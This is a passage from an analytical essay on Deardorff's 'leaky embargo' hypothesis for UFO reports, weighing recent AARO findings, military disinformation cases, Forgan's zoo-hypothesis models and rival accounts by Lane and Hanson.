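Reports from 1952 account for 43% of the cases that Blue Book never identified. The Battelle analysts suspected that articles in popular magazines had stimulated that year's reports. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of what was in the sky. Blue Book also ended in 1969, which makes it hard to compare its years with later ones.

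Recent counts have the same weakness. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America’s UFO Mythology* (2025), there were 144 official reports from 2004 to 2021 and 757 in the year after May 2023. In between, Congress set up the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) to collect them. HSDL's *2024 Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* notes that the 757 also included older incidents that earlier reports missed. The total fell to 319 the next year, and neither change is much evidence for or against visitors.

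AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* covers the year to the end of May 2025. The office resolved 114 of the 319 reports, all as ordinary things such as balloons, birds and satellites, and archived 191 because they contained too little data. Only nine, or 3%, seemed to merit further analysis by specialists. Some accounts described performance beyond known technology, but none came with technical data.

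AARO has also never received a report of harm to a witness's health, whereas Deardorff and colleagues wrote of "ample cases" of injury. Two of the new reports mention interference with an aircraft's electronics, which the 2005 paper lists as a typical effect, and AARO has not determined the cause. The most dramatic new case is a Navy report of roughly 100 airborne objects and two vessels off Virginia. DefenseScoop made it the headline when the annual report came out in July 2026 (*Pentagon investigating mysterious UAP event reported by the Navy near Virginia’s coast*, 2026). AARO is still investigating, but thinks the vessels were probably uncrewed, which suggests drones.

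Other official reviews reached similar conclusions. AARO's study of government records since 1945 found no confirmed sighting of extraterrestrial technology, according to Roll Call's *No evidence of extraterrestrial technology, report finds* (2024). NASA's 2023 independent study found no reason to attribute the existing reports to extraterrestrials and called for better sensor records. EconoTimes' *U.S. UAP Research Faces Data Gaps as Department of War Releases Records* (2026) reports that missing data still limits what investigators can determine.

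The Department of War has since released many files and videos, beginning on 8 May 2026 (Hanks, 2026, *Scientists Just Analyzed More Than 100 UAP Videos*). The eighth batch, released on 20 November, includes a CIA report from 1952 and a video of an object near a Navy vessel (Richardson, 2026, *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files*). After the first five batches, AARO still had no verifiable evidence that any case involved extraterrestrials, although hundreds remained unresolved (Brown, 2026, *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*).

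The videos cannot settle whether UFO reports are evidence of a leak. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2026), in *Limits on Kinematic Inference from the PURSUE Airborne Sensor Videos*, examined the first 112 and found none with enough information to work out an object's speed. An object's sideways speed relative to the camera is ωR, where ω is the rate, in radians per second, at which the line from the camera to the object sweeps across the sky, and R is the object's distance. A video can at best give ω, and nobody has released R. In one clip the object crosses the view at about 2.1 radians per second. At 10 metres it would be passing at 21 metres per second, like a bird near the aircraft, but at a kilometre it would be passing at 2,100 metres per second, several times the speed of sound.

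In another clip, a cargo ship provides a scale that limits the object's speed to about 0.4 times the speed of sound, so at least that object was not doing anything extraordinary. Much of the missing information probably exists, since censors blacked out parts of the displays. The US military is therefore partly responsible for the ambiguity of these videos, and visitors are not needed to explain it.

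The lack of progress is harder for Deardorff to explain now that cameras are common. In 1955, witnesses who saw a light pacing their car had only their memories to go on. Today a dashboard camera could record the light while a phone logged every turn, and other drivers might film it from different angles. If such encounters had continued at their old rate, someone should have made a recording by now that rules out planets and reflections.

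Deardorff could answer that the visitors have become more careful to keep the leak small, but under his hypothesis they should have been revealing more over those decades. Suppose there was a 60% chance that a real programme of preparation would have produced clearly better evidence by now, and a 10% chance that such evidence would have appeared without visitors. Its absence is then 40% likely under the hypothesis and 90% likely without visitors. That would bring the 3% from the generous reading of the Battelle study back down to about 1.3%.

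### Leaks from human sources

Some apparent leaks were sightings of secret aircraft. The U-2 spy plane, which the CIA began testing in 1955, flew at 60,000 feet, far above the airliners of the time, and its silver surface could look like fire at sunrise and sunset. Haines cites estimates by CIA officials that secret reconnaissance flights caused more than half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s through the 1960s. This may be too high, and it is difficult to check because Air Force investigators who knew about the flights attributed the sightings to ice crystals or layers of warm air. Deardorff and colleagues were right that officials sometimes gave explanations they knew to be false, but in these cases the officials were concealing reconnaissance flights.

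The military also planted stories. In the 1980s an Air Force colonel gave doctored photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, a secret test site in Nevada, and the owner put them on the wall. The colonel, by then retired, admitted this to Pentagon investigators in 2023, according to The Wall Street Journal. The photographs were meant to hide the development of stealth fighters by making locals who glimpsed a strange aircraft think of aliens. This was a deliberate release of weak evidence about extraterrestrials, much as Deardorff imagined, but its purpose was to mislead.

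Another deception fooled insiders. For decades, some new commanders of highly classified Air Force programmes received a picture of a saucer-like craft at their induction. Their superiors told them that they were joining a project called Yankee Blue to copy the craft's antigravity technology, and that they must never mention it. According to an official quoted in the Wall Street Journal, hundreds and hundreds of people went through this and "thought it was real". The defense secretary's office ordered an end to the practice in 2023. Investigators still do not know whether the practice was a hazing ritual, a test of loyalty or something else.

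None of this explains every report. Fake briefings cannot account for sightings of a light following a car, for example. But it weakens the testimony of retired government and military witnesses who had begun to speak out. Deardorff and colleagues listed these witnesses as an important new source of information, assuming they knew what had really happened. A retired officer can be honest, have held a high clearance and remember a secret briefing correctly, and still be repeating a story that a superior made up.

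## Whether the embargo could hold, and how the idea was received

Even if alien visitors cause some UFO reports, someone who accepts Deardorff's hypothesis still has to explain why no visitor has broken the embargo openly. One landing in a full football stadium would end it, whether the crew came from a rival civilization, belonged to a dissenting faction or had got lost.

### One rule for everyone

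Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argue in a recent paper, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024), that if civilizations are common, all of them would need to agree on the same rules for the zoo. They add that civilizations may have had to keep those rules ever since the first colonizing one appeared, perhaps billions of years ago. Olaf Stapledon anticipated this problem in his 1937 novel *Star Maker*, in which different races want different policies for the galaxy.

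In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024), Crawford and Schulze-Makuch reason that the urge to colonize must vary among civilizations, so the more civilizations there have been, the more of them should be strongly expansionist. This objection therefore doesn't depend on knowing what any particular civilization wants.

On the most optimistic assumptions in Crawford's (2026) *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, a new technological civilization arises somewhere in the galaxy every year, which makes about ten billion over the galaxy's history. Crawford thinks the only viable answers to the Fermi paradox are that extraterrestrials are hiding from us or that they have always been very rare. Crawford leans towards rarity because so many civilizations would be unlikely to all follow the same rule.

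The first civilization might have taught its rule to all the others. Thomas Hair argued in 2011 that it could have had the galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years, long enough to shape whoever came next. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, replied that distance matters as well as time, because no influence travels faster than light. For each civilization and the next one to arise, Forgan calculated

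H = c²T² − D²,

where T is the time between their arrivals, D is the distance between them and c is the speed of light. If H is positive, a signal from the earlier civilization can arrive before the later one is able to receive it. If H is negative, the later civilization has already begun to develop its own customs. Two civilizations on opposite sides of the galaxy might be 50,000 light-years apart, for example. The earlier one is too late if the other arises after 10,000 years, but has plenty of time if the other arises after a million.

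In a simple model that gave civilizations random places and dates, H kept switching between positive and negative. Forgan also ran a more detailed simulation of the galaxy's stars and planets, and the chain of influence broke at least once in each of 30 runs, even when complex life was rare. A shared rule is still possible when the chain breaks, because H compares each civilization only with the next, and a first civilization that survived long enough could reach the later ones directly.

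*The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan, 2016) sorted civilizations into groups, each consisting of a founder and the civilizations it could reach in time. With 500 civilizations, a single "Galactic Club" required an average lifetime of more than about 250,000 years, and it formed more easily if the civilizations arose close together in time. When civilizations lasted 100,000 years and arose over a period of roughly 100 million years, each one formed its own group if there were 300 or fewer.

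Forgan acknowledges that these groups are only a starting point. They could later meet and negotiate, or one could force its rule on the rest. Our region might also belong to a group committed to avoiding contact, though its neighbours could ignore the "local signage". Deardorff's embargo therefore requires only somebody who can control traffic near Earth, not the agreement of the whole galaxy. But they would have to keep that control as the stars drift past one another and bring new neighbours.

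According to Centauri Dreams' *FTL Technologies and Inflation Theory* (2005), Deardorff and his co-authors took faster-than-light travel seriously. Such travel would remove the limit in Forgan's models and let a central authority respond quickly to trespassers, but it would also let far more trespassers reach Earth.

### What leakiness changes

A leaky embargo is much easier to maintain than a sealed one because it can survive the sightings that would end a sealed embargo. It fails only if a visitor leaves evidence that society cannot dismiss.

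Suppose ten independent parties can reach Earth, and each has a 1% chance per year of giving itself away. The chance that none of them does so in 80 years is

0.99^(10 × 80) = 0.99^800 ≈ 0.03%.

Now suppose that only one breach in a hundred is conclusive. Each party's yearly chance of ending the embargo falls to 0.01%, and the chance of no conclusive breach is

0.9999^800 ≈ 92%.

Suppose ten parties each have a 1% chance per year of breaching the embargo, and one breach in a hundred produces conclusive evidence. We should then expect about eight breaches in 80 years, with a 92% chance that all of them are inconclusive. A leaky embargo could survive those breaches, which is a real advantage over a sealed one, though both rates are made up. With a hundred parties instead of ten, the chance that every breach is inconclusive drops to 45%.

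The parties may not be independent either. If one authority polices all ten so closely that they succeed or fail together, they count as a single party, and even a sealed embargo has a 45% chance of lasting 80 years. On the other hand, one open breach could lead to others, since the remaining parties would have little reason to keep the secret.

More seriously, the calculation covers only accidental breaches. A faction that opposed the embargo would make its breach as conclusive as possible, so the one-in-a-hundred reduction would not apply. If just one of the ten parties had a 1% chance each year of deliberately making open contact, the embargo would again have only a 45% chance of surviving, before counting any accidents.

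A leaky embargo could allow inconclusive contacts, but leakiness doesn't explain why nobody settled Earth, because colonization would be unmistakable. For ten parties to have an even chance of all leaving Earth alone for a billion years, each one's chance of settling it in any given year would have to be about one in 14 billion. Amri Wandel has suggested that extraterrestrials may be interested only in technological societies, in which case they would have needed to hide for just a few centuries or millennia. They would still have had to leave Earth unsettled before then.

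The calculation also doesn't favour Deardorff's planned leak over carelessness, because careless aliens would produce the same eight inconclusive breaches without any wish to prepare us for contact. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) points out that the strict zoo hypothesis assumes the aliens can control their own trespassers and accidental disclosures. Ball also considered looser versions, including one in which they occasionally dabble in our affairs.

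Planning the leaks would require more agreement among the extraterrestrials, who would have to decide how much to show as well as when to stay hidden. But the leaks would also help them, because a society used to dubious reports of flying saucers would more easily dismiss an accidental sighting.

### The rest of the sky

Even a well-managed leak at Earth would not explain most of the Great Silence. Astronomers have found no accepted signals from other stars and no confirmed large-scale engineering, such as swarms of solar collectors around a star. The science fiction writer James Cambias, whom Centauri Dreams quotes, argues that "you can't have a Zoo without Zookeepers", and that a civilization capable of large interstellar operations would give off heat and radiation and have to warn others away from the zoo. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch add that it would be hard to hide the many inhabited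 planets such a galaxy would contain.

The speed of light makes it hard for the embargo to cover distant signals. A radio signal that reaches us today from 5,000 light-years away left when the first cities were new. The senders could not have known by ordinary means that anyone here would build a radio telescope. To keep such signals from us, they would have had to stay quiet for the sake of any species that might one day listen.

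There are several decent replies. The senders may be too far away. If civilizations last a thousand years, Crawford's optimistic assumptions imply that about a thousand exist now and that the nearest is probably several thousand light-years away, where our searches could plausibly miss it. Advanced technology may also be quieter than Cambias thinks. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that miniaturization and efficient computing would reduce a civilization's need for energy. Crawford also grants that extraterrestrials who wanted to hide could disguise many of their activities as natural processes.

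Any of these explanations could be true, but none involves a leak. Deardorff would have to add one to his hypothesis to explain the quiet sky, and most would explain it equally well if no visitors were here.

Crawford goes further and rejects alien visitors altogether. If they cause UFO reports, Crawford argues, the galaxy must be highly populated, and nothing else suggests that it is. This argument is too hasty, because a single old civilization would have had time to reach Earth, as estimates by Hart and Jones suggest. It would not need to send colonists, since it could use the probes Lane describes, which build copies of themselves from local material.

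### Other reasons to stay half hidden

Lane and the economist Robin Hanson both offer accounts in which alien visitors cause some UFO reports, but neither relies on Deardorff's idea that the visitors are benevolently preparing humanity for contact.

Lane's self-interested watchers would secretly study a civilization until the danger it posed outweighed what they could still learn from it, and then destroy it. Lane borrows part of this from the novelist Liu Cixin's "dark forest", a universe in which every civilization is an armed hunter that shoots at any other it finds. The idea avoids the coordination problem because a single hunter can silence everyone else in its territory by killing them or frightening them into hiding.

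An anonymous reviewer thought it absurd that such sophisticated spies would accidentally reveal themselves. Lane answers that spies make mistakes, and that some disclosures may be intentional. The watchers might, for example, show themselves to test a country's defences, relying on our assumption that nobody is here. Lane adds that the answer is more convincing if genuine sightings are rare. That restriction is sensible, but it also means we can learn very little from the thousands of reports on file.

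Lane's main example is an encounter off California in November 2004. Radar operators on the US Navy cruiser Princeton had tracked objects that seemed to drop from 28,000 feet to sea level in less than a second. Four airmen in two fighters sent to investigate saw a smooth white object, 40 to 50 feet long, that darted above the water and then vanished. Seconds later the Princeton reportedly picked it up about 60 miles away, at the fighters' secret patrol point. If the reports are accurate, the encounter looks more like a test of defences than a lesson for the public. But the Navy has released only part of one video and none of the radar data, so nobody outside the Navy can check the most impressive details.

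*UFOs*, an essay on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, starts from the lack of visible alien activity in the sky and supposes that life begins only about once per million galaxies. A rock carried life to the crowded stellar nursery where the Sun was born, and other rocks spread it among thousands of young stars there. The first civilization to arise on one of these sibling planets appeared millions of years ago. Because it has few siblings to control, its government can enforce a ban on colonizing the galaxy or visibly rebuilding it. In this account, the ban explains both why the sky looks lifeless and why the visitors never took Earth.

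Humans might one day break the ban. In Hanson's account, the alien visitors could destroy us but would rather have us obey willingly, so they try to put themselves at the top of our status ladder. They show us brief, impressive glimpses of themselves and say nothing, because we would probably hate some of what we learned about them. According to *Explaining all the weird UFO aliens* on Overcoming Bias, they probably keep force in reserve.

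| | Deardorff | Lane | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the visitors want | to prepare us for open contact | security and information | our obedience to a ban on expansion |
| Why people see them | planned leaks | mistakes, accidents and tests | displays meant to impress |
| Why the sky is quiet | needs a further assumption | others are dead or in hiding | the ban forbids visible engineering |
| What should happen next | more or clearer signs | no steady trend, and an attack if we become dangerous | more displays, and perhaps force if we defy the ban |

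Hanson's account explains the quiet sky best, because it applies a single rule to both the sky and the Earth. Deardorff's is the only one of the three in which the signs have to build towards something, so the lack of progress since 1947 counts most against it. Deardorff and colleagues also suggest that the visitors stay hidden partly because they value knowledge from "uncontaminated species". But Lane observes that learning about extraterrestrials could change a culture's course and make what it produces less distinctive, so a gradual programme to educate us about visitors would itself contaminate us.

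Hanson says his story "isn't crazy" but doesn't claim that it is true, and the status motive is hard to believe. *Point by point reply to Yudkowsky on UFOs* quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that aliens who wanted status would have "much better strategies than generating disreputable UFO stories". It answers that Hanson's explanation for occasional visibility is only one of many possible ones. That is true, but Yudkowsky's objection also applies to Deardorff's hypothesis, because stories that people ridicule are a poor way to begin educating them.

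In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimated a one in ten chance that aliens waiting here would be evasive without hiding completely, and many readers thought that was too high. Even with his estimate, someone who saw a 1% chance of visitors near Earth should put the chance of half-hidden visitors at only 0.1% before looking at any reports. The alien teachers in Deardorff's hypothesis would account for only part of that 0.1%, which would also cover Lane's spies, Hanson's status-seekers and any others who might be careless.

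### A quiet reception

Deardorff's papers appear to have drawn few published replies. Forgan's 2016 paper and Lane's 2025 article both discuss why extraterrestrials might hide from us, but neither cites him. Crawford rejects the idea that visitors cause UFO reports but does not mention the leaky embargo.

Deardorff got a hearing in September 1988, when he contributed to an exchange in the magazine Physics Today on whether humanity should take up the search for extraterrestrials. The exchange, *Seti* (Field, McDonough and colleagues, 1988), also included Jill Tarter, a leading figure in the radio search, and Frank Tipler, who had argued that extraterrestrial civilizations do not exist.

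The 2005 paper drew some press attention. The news site Space.com covered it in *ET Visitors*, where Deardorff's co-author Bernard Haisch complained that modern physics predicts visits while scientists scoff at any possible evidence of them in UFO reports. Centauri Dreams summarized the paper sympathetically that November, but neither article was a scholarly reply.

A taboo may explain some of the neglect. Lane blames the taboo largely on the complaint that nobody would cross interstellar space just to hide badly. This complaint leads academics to treat the whole extraterrestrial hypothesis as implausible and demand extraordinary evidence for it. Lane points out that an alien craft's arrival would not overturn any established scientific theory. *The Search for Technosignatures* also describes a "UAP taboo", in which vicious circles prevent serious study.

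Lane's best precedent is the rogue wave. Sailors had long described enormous waves that appeared without warning, but scientists refused to believe the reports until 1995, when such a wave struck a Norwegian oil platform that had good instruments. The case suggests that scientists can be wrong to dismiss witnesses. But unlike waves, Deardorff's visitors deliberately avoid leaving such a good record, so scientists who accepted this lesson would still have trouble evaluating the leaky embargo hypothesis.

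Even researchers with no prejudice against the hypothesis probably neglected it because it gave them little to study. They can test whether a particular object was a bird, or look for waste heat from a distant star, but Deardorff's papers suggest little else to investigate. Anyone who doubts that civilizations would keep a common rule can raise that objection against the better-known zoo hypothesis instead.

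### Billy Meier and the problem of hoaxes

Deardorff's other beliefs probably did not help the hypothesis's reception. He defended Billy Meier, a Swiss man who claimed repeated contact with extraterrestrials and produced photographs of their "beamships". He also thought the Talmud of Jmmanuel, the text linked to Meier, was an authentic early source of the Gospel of Matthew, according to *Jim Deardorff*, a page on From the High Desert, a fan site about the late-night radio host Art Bell, who had Deardorff as a guest.

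In a letter printed by the sceptics' site The NESS (2011), Deardorff told its blogger to apologize to Meier for calling him a hoaxer. He argued that if Meier had used a model craft and a miniature tree, they would have had to be 40 or 50 feet from the camera, with a pole about as long to hold the string. The blogger replied that Deardorff had made many logical and scientific errors.

Deardorff's argument is an ordinary one that other people can check, but it is weak. A photograph shows an object's apparent size, and a craft seven metres wide at 150 metres looks as large as a 65-centimetre model at 14 metres. If Deardorff's measurements were right, a hoax would have been awkward to stage, but a determined hoaxer could still have managed it with a long pole.

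The leaky embargo hypothesis makes it tempting to excuse much worse evidence, such as a photograph with a suspicious line above the craft that looks like a string. If half of all hoaxed photographs had a flaw like this and only 1% of genuine ones did, the flaw would favour a hoax by 50 to 1. But visitors who want sceptics to be able to dismiss them might arrange for such flaws in half of the genuine photographs too. The flaw would then not be evidence either way, and anyone who reasons like this loses one of the best ways to detect fraud.

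Deardorff's hypothesis doesn't require the visitors to make real encounters look faked. He could have said that they only show too little to convince us. Signs of fabrication would then count against a photograph as they normally do, and the hypothesis would still cover reports of a light following a car. Without a limit of this kind, a proponent has no principled way to exclude hoaxes.

None of this refutes the argument for a leaky embargo, because its premises about ethics, shock and secrecy do not depend on Meier's claims. Nor are Deardorff's three co-authors in 2005 responsible for his views on the Gospels. His judgement matters more where readers have to rely on it, as when the 2005 paper describes certain UFO reports as high-quality. Readers who think he was badly wrong about Meier's photographs have good reason to check those reports independently.
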